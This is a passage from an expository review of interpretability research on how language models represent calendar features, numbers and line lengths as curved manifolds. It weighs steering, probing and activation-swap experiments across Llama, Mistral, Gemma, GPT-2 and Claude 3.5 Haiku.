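Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the feature instead of the text. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. They first assume that each value has its own direction in the activation space, and that this direction changes continuously with the value. This implies that the activations have the same topology as the feature, so a loop of dates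 becomes a loop of activations. The proof is short and relies mostly on the assumption.

They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two directions falls smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows. From this they prove that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the feature. If the second assumption holds, measuring the curve shows what scale the model uses. In GPT-2 small, which came out in 2019, the years 1900 to 1999 lie in almost perfect order but are not evenly spaced. Their distances fit the logarithm of 2019 minus the year much better than they fit even spacing, with a correlation of 0.99. On that logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as that from 1900 to 1909.

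Modell and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why training should produce activations that meet these assumptions. Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation for word embeddings, but it doesn't fully fit the first theory, which requires association to have a smooth peak at distance zero. In the Wikipedia counts, association falls roughly exponentially with distance, so the peak is sharp. If the calendar were continuous, the resulting curve would wiggle at ever finer scales and have infinite length. In practice, an embedding with few dimensions leaves out the highest-frequency waves, so the conflict may not matter much. Neither team edited a model's activations to see whether its output would change.

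### A circle that saves space

A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, the others also appear slightly active. Researchers usually regard interference as noise, and think a network should keep the overlaps small and filter out what remains. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can help when features tend to occur together.

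The experiment used an autoencoder rather than a language model. The autoencoder receives a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, compresses it into a much smaller set of numbers, and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. When the list was compressed to 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helps reconstruction because a passage that contains one is more likely to contain the other. If a passage mentions every month, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

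The autoencoder uses a circle only when it is short of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial features that were correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a ring. Networks with somewhat more dimensions placed the features in opposite pairs, and networks with twelve gave each feature its own direction, with no ring. Extra dimensions do not remove the circle from word embeddings, because embeddings are trained to reproduce the associations themselves. The autoencoder only has to recover the words, and with enough dimensions it does this best without a circle.

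Prieto and colleagues have a complete mathematical account only for autoencoders without a non-linear filter, where the best solution keeps the directions in which the data vary most, as principal component analysis does. For networks with the filter, they rely on experiments and don't have a full theory of when a network will exploit overlap and when it will suppress it.

Prieto and colleagues also trained networks in which a shape could not have come from correlations. One had to give the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others, yet the network arranged them in a map because the task required it. When they kept only the map coordinates and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22.4%, which is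 no better than guessing among four quadrants.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of shape apart by checking whether a shape mirrors correlations in the data. If there are no correlations, the shape must come from the task. The test does not help with months, because text would produce their circle whether or not the model had a use for it. A model may still use a shape that comes from the statistics of text. Word statistics probably explain both the circle of months, which Llama-3.1-8B does not rotate to answer calendar questions, and the circle of weekdays, whose points Llama 3 8B does use.

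### Rearranging words with a prompt

A prompt can also give words a new geometry without changing the model's weights. The new arrangement exists only while the model processes that prompt.

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a square grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on the grid, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. The prompt never described the grid. After enough steps, the words' average activations in deeper layers formed the same grid. The same happened with rings and hexagonal lattices, although for rings the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the model is doing something similar to factorising the co-occurrences within the prompt.

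Weekdays were harder to rearrange. When Park and colleagues put them on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions of variation continued to show the normal week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still predicted valid neighbours in the new order when it had enough context.

To test whether the model uses the new geometry, they edited the activation of the last word so that its coordinates along the two main directions matched those of another word. On the ring of unrelated words, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without an edit and 17% after a random edit. Editing three directions raised the 61% to 77%. So the model uses these coordinates, at least as labels for the words.

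*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler account of how the model finds a neighbour. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. In a random walk this always gives a valid step, and disabling the heads makes the model much worse at the task. Park and colleagues had argued against copying because accuracy did not rise as they would expect if the model copied perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. Their result doesn't rule out a circuit that becomes more reliable with repetition. The coordinate edit can't settle whether the model is copying, because an induction circuit that mistakes one word for another would also predict the other word's neighbours.

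Models also make little use of the new geometry later in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models predicted valid next words when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, only a few tokens later, although the geometry had formed equally well. In another task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "move two cells down the grid" and had to apply it to a new word. Even on the small grid, accuracy reached only about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues found that the same words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples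 than in the walk, so the geometry was already partly lost when the models had to apply the rule.

### Stating the order outright

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, stated a rule instead of using a random walk, for example that the only valid order of the days begins with Wednesday and Monday. They averaged the activations for each day at the last token of the prompt and measured how well the distances between days matched each order, with 1 for perfect agreement. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the stated order scored 0.87 and the normal week −0.03. This looks like the opposite of what Park and colleagues found, but the difference may partly come from which tokens each study measured. At the token for the day itself, the Gemma model also still had the normal order, and the stated order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence.

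A rule can also change the kind of shape. When David and Fomin declared some days to be the parents of others, the activations stopped forming a ring and separated into layers by depth in the family tree. Everyday nouns with no natural order also formed rings or layered trees, depending on the rule. These layers only loosely resembled a tree, because parents and children lay farthest apart, and David and Fomin don't claim that the activations reproduce the whole tree.

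They then tested whether the models use this representation by asking which day comes next and swapping in another day's activation at the day's token. Under both the stated order and the normal one, the Gemma model always answered with the day after the swapped-in one in that order, where chance would be 14%. Only the larger models passed cleanly under both orders. In the smallest Gemma, the swap worked in up to 90% of cases under the stated order but never under the normal one.

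David and Fomin conclude that the model computes with a map rather than looking up the answer. The result rules out a fixed table of successors in the weights, which would give the same answer under both orders. But the prompt lists the days in the new order, so a model could pass the test perfectly by finding the swapped day in that list and reading off the next entry. The swap also replaced the whole activation at the day's token, while the ring was measured at the end of the prompt. As David and Fomin acknowledge, the swap shows that the model uses the day's identity, but not that it uses the ring.

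Their accuracy figures give some reason to doubt that the Gemma model rotates a point around the ring. It always names the next day in a stated order correctly, but when it must answer at once, it correctly answers only 57% of questions that require one to six steps. When it writes out each step, it answers all of them correctly. If it could rotate a point around the ring, six steps should be hardly more difficult than one, so it seems more likely that it follows the order one day at a time.

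## The weekday circle: what lies between the days

The weekday circle, like the circle of months, probably comes from word statistics, but researchers have studied more closely how models use it. Two teams saw signs that the circle is continuous, with meaningful positions between the days. A third team later edited the circle in an early layer and found seven separate positions with nothing identifiable between them.

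### How the circle was found

Engels and colleagues searched for any feature that needs several dimensions, not weekdays in particular. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. To cover a circle with only a few directions active at a time, the dictionary needs many directions spread around it, and neighbouring ones point almost the same way. So they grouped similar directions together. For GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by hand. One group had the weekdays in order around a circle, and others had the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also has circles of weekdays and months.

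Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about adding days to a weekday, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 got 8 right, or 16%, when guessing would give 14%. GPT-2 therefore has a clear weekday circle, but the circle does not help it with this task.

For most of their edits, they found the plane of the circle by fitting it to the weekday labels. In layer 8 of Mistral, they also tried the plane from the autoencoder. After they moved the activation to another day in that plane, the original answer scored on average 2.01 below the new one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they applied both layer-8 planes in layer 6, the fitted plane had no effect, but the autoencoder's plane still gave a difference of 2.32. The search that found the autoencoder's plane took no account of the model's answers, yet the plane controls them. This makes it unlikely that the circle is a product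 of the fitting.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius. They concluded that the angle encodes the day in layer 5 of Mistral. An angle could take many more than seven values, so they checked whether time of day shifts it. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 activations in the weekday plane. The activations for early phrases lay slightly towards the previous day, and those for late phrases towards the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously, but they didn't test whether changing the position would change the hour the model predicts.

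A few words also lie between the main points on the Mistral circles, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. I would not read much into this, since a weekend is both days rather than a moment between them, and a word that often occurs near two days would end up between them anyway.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues studied the circle formed by the answers, whereas Engels and colleagues had edited the day named in the question. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same kind of question and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, choosing a late layer so that the geometry would be fully formed. They then averaged the activations for each correct answer, so the point for Wednesday is the average over all questions whose answer is Wednesday. They connected the seven averages with a closed cubic spline, a smooth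 curve that passes exactly through every point.

Their second curve runs through the model's outputs, each of which is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two outputs p and q is

d = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the model were always certain, any two different answers would be exactly 1 apart, and the outputs would not form a circle. The circle comes from the small probabilities left over for other days. Suppose that the model gives 90% to the right day and 5% to each of its neighbours. The outputs for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.76 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. Llama's real outputs also favour neighbouring days enough to form a loop in calendar order.

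Distances along the output curve correlate at 0.99 with distances along the activation curve, but at only 0.89 with straight-line distances between activations. The 0.99 is weaker evidence about the arcs than it looks, because both curves are smooth by construction and run through the days in the same order. If the days are spaced fairly evenly on both, the correlation has to be high. It would be just as high if the model never produced an activation between two days.

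The steering experiment does test the arcs. For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one to the other in 50 steps, once along the curve and once in a straight line, and recorded the output at each step. They measured how unnatural each output was by its distance from the closest point on the output curve, this time using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), and added up the 50 distances. The total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Results were similar for the other tasks, with totals of 0.36 against 1.09 for months and 5.21 against 13.49 for people's ages.

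Suppose that, in the earlier 90% example, one step gives an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday. The closest natural outputs are those for Monday and Thursday, both at a distance of 0.40. An average straight path therefore departs from natural outputs about as much as if two or three of its 50 steps were split like this and the rest matched natural outputs exactly. The difference is statistically solid, but most outputs on the straight path must be nearly natural.

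The two edits also changed different amounts of the activation. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 main dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while steering in a straight line replaced all of it. This should not make the weekday comparison unfair to the straight line, because 49 prompts can't vary in more than 48 dimensions, so the part outside the 64 was the same for every prompt.

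The reverse test, from outputs back to activations, started its search from the straight line, so the starting point did not favour a bend. The activations it found still followed the fitted curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. This is the most convincing of the results, because many different activations could have produced the same outputs. But it is mostly evidence about the points for the days themselves, because a path from Monday to Thursday along the output curve has to pass through the outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the obvious way to produce those is to pass near the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday.

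Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary for general readers, correctly notes that the two geometries needn't have matched, since a path through the activations could have produced messy and unrelated changes in the output. In layer 28 they do match. The summary goes further and calls representation geometry a window into the inner world of neural networks, but only four layers remain between layer 28 and the output, so a match there doesn't tell us much about what the earlier layers do with the shape.

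### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues therefore made their edits in layer 2, at the weekday token, and let the rest of the network process them. They drew on earlier work about how models respond to small changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, reported that activations lie in regions where a small change hardly affects the output, separated by boundaries where it has a large effect. These regions appear during training and become more distinct in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, described how, as one moves gradually from one input's activation to another's, the output barely changes for most of the way and then changes suddenly.

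If the ring is continuous, equal steps around it should have roughly equal effects, but if it consists of seven separate states, the effects should be small near each day and large in between. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" rather than questions about weekdays, because a question pushes the model to answer with a weekday and might itself create the uneven pattern. Weekday names get 74% of the next-token probability on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, compared with 2% at the end of Gupta and colleagues' sentences.

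The output and the layer-28 activation changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days, and this contrast grew from layer to layer. The team also measured directly how much a tiny change in layer 2 alters the layer-28 activation, using a grid that covered the ring, its interior and some of the space outside it. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the areas of low sensitivity extended outwards from the ring like spokes. This agrees with the earlier finding in Mistral that the angle encodes the day.

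The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

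The contrast is large only along the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it is modest even there. The higher sensitivity in other directions is the more interesting sign that a point between two days is unnatural, because it can't come simply from one day's name replacing another's. But this increase is only 9% for a random direction in Llama, and it is absent in GPT-2 XL.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the steps appear only because English has seven words for weekdays. They removed the weekday names from the model's possible outputs and measured again. The overall effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained, and they also appeared in words unrelated to weekdays.

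### Looking for something between the days

The arcs between days could still mean something even if the response is step-like, so Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that would produce activations there. They first varied the time of day, with sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday". The activation at the weekday token reflected the hour, but almost entirely along a separate direction, at 88 degrees to the weekday plane. Within the plane, they reproduced the shift that Engels and colleagues had seen, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next, but it never exceeded 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if noon sat at the day's own position and midnight halfway to the next, 11 pm should be at least 20 degrees away. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of about the same size as the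 hour did.

A push halfway along the arc from Wednesday to Thursday moves the model's predicted time for an event by about a minute, no more than a random push of the same size does. If the arc represented the passing of time, the push should move the prediction by many hours. An equal push in the late–early direction moves it by more than an hour, so the model can evidently use information about time at the weekday token, but it doesn't get that information from the position on the ring.

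The other candidate was uncertainty about which day is meant. The team wrote thousands of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly they favoured one day. The activations stayed close to one day's spoke and moved inwards, whereas on a continuous ring an even split should lie on the arc between the two days. For days two apart, the activations' average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. The average activation of such sentences can lie between the two days even if no single activation does, because some fall on one spoke and some on the other.

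This evidence is weakest for pairs of neighbouring days, whose arcs matter most, because their two spokes are too close for the groups to separate cleanly.

The last test used ordinary web text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts that end in the name of a weekday and recorded the layer-28 activation at that name. These activations appear to fill the gaps between days, since those for a single day scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. The context could be moving a day around the ring, or it could be moving the entire ring. To distinguish these, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes any movement that all seven days share. The scatter fell to 0.23, so most of it had come from contexts that move the whole ring without turning it.

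I find this convincing, but English word order limits what it can show. The time of day often comes after the weekday, as in "Monday night", and a model's activation at "Monday" can't depend on the words after it. Excerpts that end at the weekday leave out all of these cases, as well as "weekend".

### Why the two experiments disagree

The smooth changes and the steps were found in the same model, so the difference must come from the experiments. Gupta and colleagues repeated both edits on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Editing the last token in layer 28 again gave smooth changes, while editing the weekday token in layer 2 gave steps.

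The simplest explanation is the number of layers that follow the edit. After an edit at layer 28, the model turns the activation almost directly into a score for each word, so a mixture of two days produces a mixture of their scores. After an edit at layer 2, the signal passes through most of the network, and each layer can weaken small departures from a familiar activation or strengthen large ones. Over enough layers, this turns a gradual change in the activation into a sudden switch in the output. The response at layer 28 would be smooth whether or not the earlier layers had ever used the arcs.

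The edit in layer 2 changed the day in the question, and the edit in layer 28 changed the day in the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that edits to the first circle produce the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, falling to 0% by layer 22. Edits to the second circle have no effect before layer 18 and succeed 83% of the time in layer 31. This fits the finding of Engels and colleagues that the models copy the day to the last token in layers 15 to 17. Once the models have copied it, the circle at the weekday token no longer affects the answer.

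Gupta and colleagues note that the high sensitivity between days might depend on how they drew the curve, a method they copied from Wurgaft and colleagues. Weekday names account for much but not all of the effect. Researchers don't yet know what causes stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks where natural activations lie. Weekdays are also especially likely to show seven steps, because there are only seven of them.

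### How strongly the models use the circle

The models clearly use the circle at the first of the three strengths, as a set of labels. Moving the activation to another day's position changes the answer accordingly in three models and with several ways of finding the plane. None of these experiments shows that the labels must be in calendar order. Nobody has yet scrambled the seven positions and retrained the later layers to see whether the order matters.

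At the second strength, where positions between days have meaning, the answer depends on the layer. For the day in the question, every test so far has been negative. For the day in the answer, a position on the arc in layer 28 has a sensible effect, a prediction split between two neighbouring days. We don't know whether the model ever puts an activation there by itself. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged over questions with the same answer, which hides any activation between the averages. Gupta and colleagues tested uncertainty at the end of a statement, not at the token where the model is about to answer. A small experiment could settle this by checking whether activations lie on the arc for questions where the model splits its prediction between two days.

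One result hints that they might not. When Wurgaft and colleagues gave the larger Llama 3.1 70B harder questions, with up to 20 days to add, its answers became less certain, and the averages for harder questions formed separate rings, stacked roughly like a cylinder. The model therefore stores at least some of its uncertainty in movement off the ring rather than along it, much as in Gupta and colleagues' sentences.

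Llama-3.1-8B answers these questions by ordinary addition, so the third strength, computing by rotation, doesn't apply to it. Engels and colleagues had suspected some form of rotation in Mistral because they found a very clear circle for the answer in its late layers. In Llama, at least, such a circle appears only after the model has computed the sum.

### A quantity with values in between

Seven steps may be what we should expect from seven words, but the mean of a distribution can take any value. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, without stating its mean or standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the true distribution. Its activations for means between 300 and 700 formed a smooth, strongly curved line, and those for standard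 deviations between 20 and 200 formed another.

There is much better evidence here that the positions between the measured points are meaningful. The team trained probes to distinguish nine means, 50 apart, and found that probes for nearby means were similar. They could also closely approximate the probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. The same test can't be run on weekdays, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. The steering result described earlier also supports this, since the predictions had a mean near 500 and roughly the right width, as expected from an intermediate value.

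Even so, the model does not always stay on the curve. When the numbers suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean followed quickly, but the predicted spread first grew and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. So a path that holds the spread constant works well for steering the model, but the model doesn't follow that path when it changes its own estimate. The two curves also don't combine simply, since adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation gave the wrong activations when both changed at once.

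Sarfati and colleagues worked only with numbers in small models, and didn't look for the parts of the network that produce or read the curves. They steered along the curve in the last layer, where steering between weekdays would also look smooth. The natural next experiment is to move the estimated mean in an early layer and see whether the predictions still change gradually.

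## Calendar arithmetic: a circle that the addition does not use

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and converting 14 to February, not by rotating around that circle. Feucht and colleagues showed this by tracing the calculation through the model, which directly tests the third strength of use. The addition does use circles, but these represent numbers and have periods such as 5 and 10 rather than 12.

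### What rotation would predict

Rotation was a reasonable guess, because small transformers trained only on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, use circles to calculate. For months, it would work like the weekday rotation described earlier, and half a turn would take August to February.

If Llama worked this way, the early layers would hold the starting month on a circle at the month's token. Some later layer would combine the month and the number of months at one token and turn the point around the circle. From that layer on, the token would hold the answer's position on the 12-month circle, and the model would not need to represent the 14. Crossing from December to January would also make no difference, since a circle has no beginning.

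The model's answers alone contradict that last prediction. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 288 questions, combining each starting month with one to twenty-four months, and it answered 65.3% correctly. It made no mistakes when the sum stayed within 12, but got only 55.0% right when the sum went past December. The second group includes all the long intervals, which might be harder for some other reason, but the gap remains among intervals of up to twelve months. There, the published accuracies imply that the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year and only 52 of the 78 that cross into the next. This counts against rotation, though it doesn't tell us what the model does instead.

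### Where the month meets the number

Feucht and colleagues looked for the layer that combines the two inputs by swapping parts of the activations at the last token between questions. They chose the parts with distributed alignment search, allowing at most eight dimensions for each variable in the month and weekday questions. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

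Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer in 93.4% of new pairs for the starting month and 97.5% for the number of months. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while a different part of the activation controlled the final answer in 85.2% of pairs. So the model seems to combine the starting month and the number of months largely in this MLP. Separate searches for weekdays and hours of the day found the same location, with success rates of at least 94% for every variable. In plain addition, the sum also appeared after this MLP.

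As described earlier, probes find no reliable circle for the answer at this token until layers 22 to 25. On its own this is weak evidence, because those probes searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most, and a smaller circle could lie outside them. Even an accurate swap doesn't show whether the model holds 14 or February at layer 18, because swapping in either one would change the answer to February.

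### Reading out the 14

Feucht and colleagues settled this by swapping parts of activations between calendar questions and plain sums. They took the answer part of the activation from "6+8=" and put it into an unrelated month question at layer 18. The model answered February, the month that 14 wraps around to. Over many sums, this worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. Nothing in a prompt that contains only numbers would lead the model to place the answer on a circle of months, so the later layers must be able to convert a plain number into a month.

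The reverse swap is even harder to reconcile with rotation. When Feucht and colleagues put the answer part from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model answered 14. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September and would be the same point on a 12-month circle, but after the swap the model answered 9 for one and 21 for the other. It gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, and it never gave a month. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't store the hundreds digit in calendar questions because it never needs it.

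The swap also revealed the correct sum in 63% of the cases where the model got the month wrong, which is close to the rate for all questions. This is the evidence for the earlier claim that many of the mistakes happen when the model converts the sum to a month.

A later experiment makes this less certain. Todd and colleagues trained small additions to the MLP of a single layer, using only the correct answers. Training in almost any layer up to about 14 fixed nearly all the errors on sums from 25 to 36, which were not in the training set, while training in later layers did little. If the conversion were at fault, one would expect training in the later layers to help most. One untested possibility is that the sum is present at layer 18 but too faint for later layers to convert, and that better inputs make it clearer.

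### Adding on several circles at once

Earlier studies had already found circles for numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, reported one for each decimal digit in two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models add by turning such circles. On a circle with period T, the number x sits at x/T of a full turn, so adding two numbers means adding their angles:

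| Period | 6 | 8 (August) | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° |
| 12 (rotation among months) | 180° | 240° | 60° |

Llama appears to use circles like those in the first four rows, but not the one in the last row. The short circles, with periods 2, 5 and 10, can't identify a month by themselves. They place 4 and 14 at the same positions, but 4 means April and 14 means February, so the model also needs longer periods or some other record of the number's size. According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers, the long circles may be too imprecise to separate neighbouring numbers.

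To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for them on plain addition and then edited the circles in calendar questions at layer 18. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so setting each circle to its angle for 6 should make the model answer June. For weekdays they edited only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and for months also those with periods 20 and 50. Averaged over all questions, the model's answers followed the new sum. Probes trained without any months could therefore be used to change answers about months, and there would be no reason to expect this if the model used a separate mechanism for the calendar.

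The edit required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural radius, which weakens the evidence. No ordinary question produces such activations, so the edit may work partly through pathways that are normally inactive. It also worked unevenly. The model's answers to "seven months after January" matched most of the new sums, but its answers to "three months after January" mostly did not. Goodfire writes in its summary that the proof is in the steering, but acknowledges in a footnote that the circles were many times their natural size and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The footnote is more accurate. The swaps between months and sums are better evidence, because they inserted values that the model had produced itself.

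In an independent replication, Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, found the same circles and could steer with them. Enlarging them fivefold gave 79% success on months, compared with 66% for tenfold. But when Yudin removed all twelve probe directions at layer 18, accuracy on months fell only from 66% to 62%. New probes still found the number circles in what was left, and again after a second removal. The model may therefore hold several copies, like toy network C, which kept working when either of its two was removed. In another test in the same post, however, removing a newly trained set of twelve directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy on weekdays by more than 40 points. The post doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much the model depends on any one set.

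### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in the layer-18 MLP whose output goes largely into the answer part of the activation. For plain addition they found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. By the same criterion, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set the 28 to zero, and when they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero.

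| Task | No change | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, 1–12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, 1–7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, 1–24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so it must compute some answers in other ways.

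Each neuron has one period. A period-5 neuron responds similarly to sums that are five apart, and it writes to the period-5 circle. The outputs of all period-5 neurons add as vectors, and the total points roughly towards the angle for the sum.

Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Llama's MLP neurons can do this, because each one multiplies two numbers that it computes from the activation. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one of these numbers mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the hours to add. Feucht and colleagues suspect that this is how the model combines the inputs, but they don't show that the neurons follow the formula exactly.

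The most specific test involves two neurons that record whether the sum is odd or even. Setting both to zero moves probability from the correct month to the months on either side. The geometry predicts this shift, because removing the period-2 circle makes 14 harder to tell from 13 and 15 but no harder to tell from 16. There is no reason to expect general damage to the model to produce this pattern.

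When Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on correct months, the number circles at layer 18 also became more regular. Their fit to ideal circles (R²) rose by 0.23 on average for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 for other periods. But copying the sharper circles into the original model barely helped, as with the geometric loss.

### What is left for the month circle to do

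The month circle is clearly present at the month's token, and the model does read the month there. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* reports an experiment that shifted the activation at that token from one month's average towards another's. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, this moved the answer towards the new month in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. The shift changed more than the position on the circle, so it doesn't prove that the model reads the month from that position. The edits to the weekday circle come closer to showing this for weekdays.

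The month already behaves like a number when it reaches the layer-18 MLP. For instance, one of the 28 neurons responds alike to June and to 06:00. Feucht and colleagues didn't trace how August becomes 8 or how 14 becomes February. The month circle may well help with the first conversion, as a set of twelve labels to look up, and the circle for the answer appears only once the second conversion is under way. Neither would make the month circle part of the addition. The model does the arithmetic with several other circles while answering the same question.

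### Weekdays and other models

Weekdays fit the account less well. When Feucht and colleagues moved weekday answers into plain addition, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. Steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and admit that this is messy.

The two numberings are more compatible than they look, because the steering for weekdays used only circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. If Monday is 5, the following Saturday is 10 and the Monday after that is 12. On those circles, 10 is the same as 0 and 12 is the same as 2. This doesn't explain why the model would start from 5. Feucht and colleagues think the problem is that weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbers.

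All these results come from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't ask which month comes four months before July, or how many months lie between July and September. They caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Yudin found strong number circles only for periods 2 and 100.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied another version of that Qwen model on seven tasks, including ones with months, weekdays and musical notes. For each task, they searched one layer for a small set of neurons that could perform most of that layer's computation for the task. For a typical pair of tasks, only about 12% of the neurons in either set were in both, whereas Llama's calendar tasks use largely the same neurons.

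They then disabled one task's neurons while the model answered a question from another task, and filled them with activations from a question in the first task. This repaired more of the damage when both questions moved the same number of steps in the same direction, by a margin equal to 65% of the loss that disabling the neurons had caused. So the tasks seem to share a way of encoding "two steps forward", even though they mostly use different neurons. But no question moved more than two steps, and every prompt gave the order of the cycle, so Qwen could have answered without adding in base 10.

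## Counting characters to the end of a line: a curve that becomes useful during training

Llama-3.1-8B does its calendar arithmetic without the month circle. There is better evidence that models compute with a curve when they break lines in text wrapped at a fixed width.

Source code, old e-mails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to know how many characters the line already holds, how many it can hold, and how long the next word is. If the limit is 50, the line "element with atomic number 13, also called" holds 42 characters. With a space before it, "tin" would bring the line to 46 and fit, while "aluminum" would bring it to 51 and have to go on the next line. People can see this on the page, but a model receives only token numbers, which don't encode each token's length. It also has to infer the limit from earlier lines.

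### The count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to the end of a line. They rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks with high probability.

When the team averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, they needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation between the averages. In these dimensions, the counts form a long, twisted curve. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe recovers it after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. Probes that choose among the 150 counts are typically off by about five characters, so the model's estimate is not exact.

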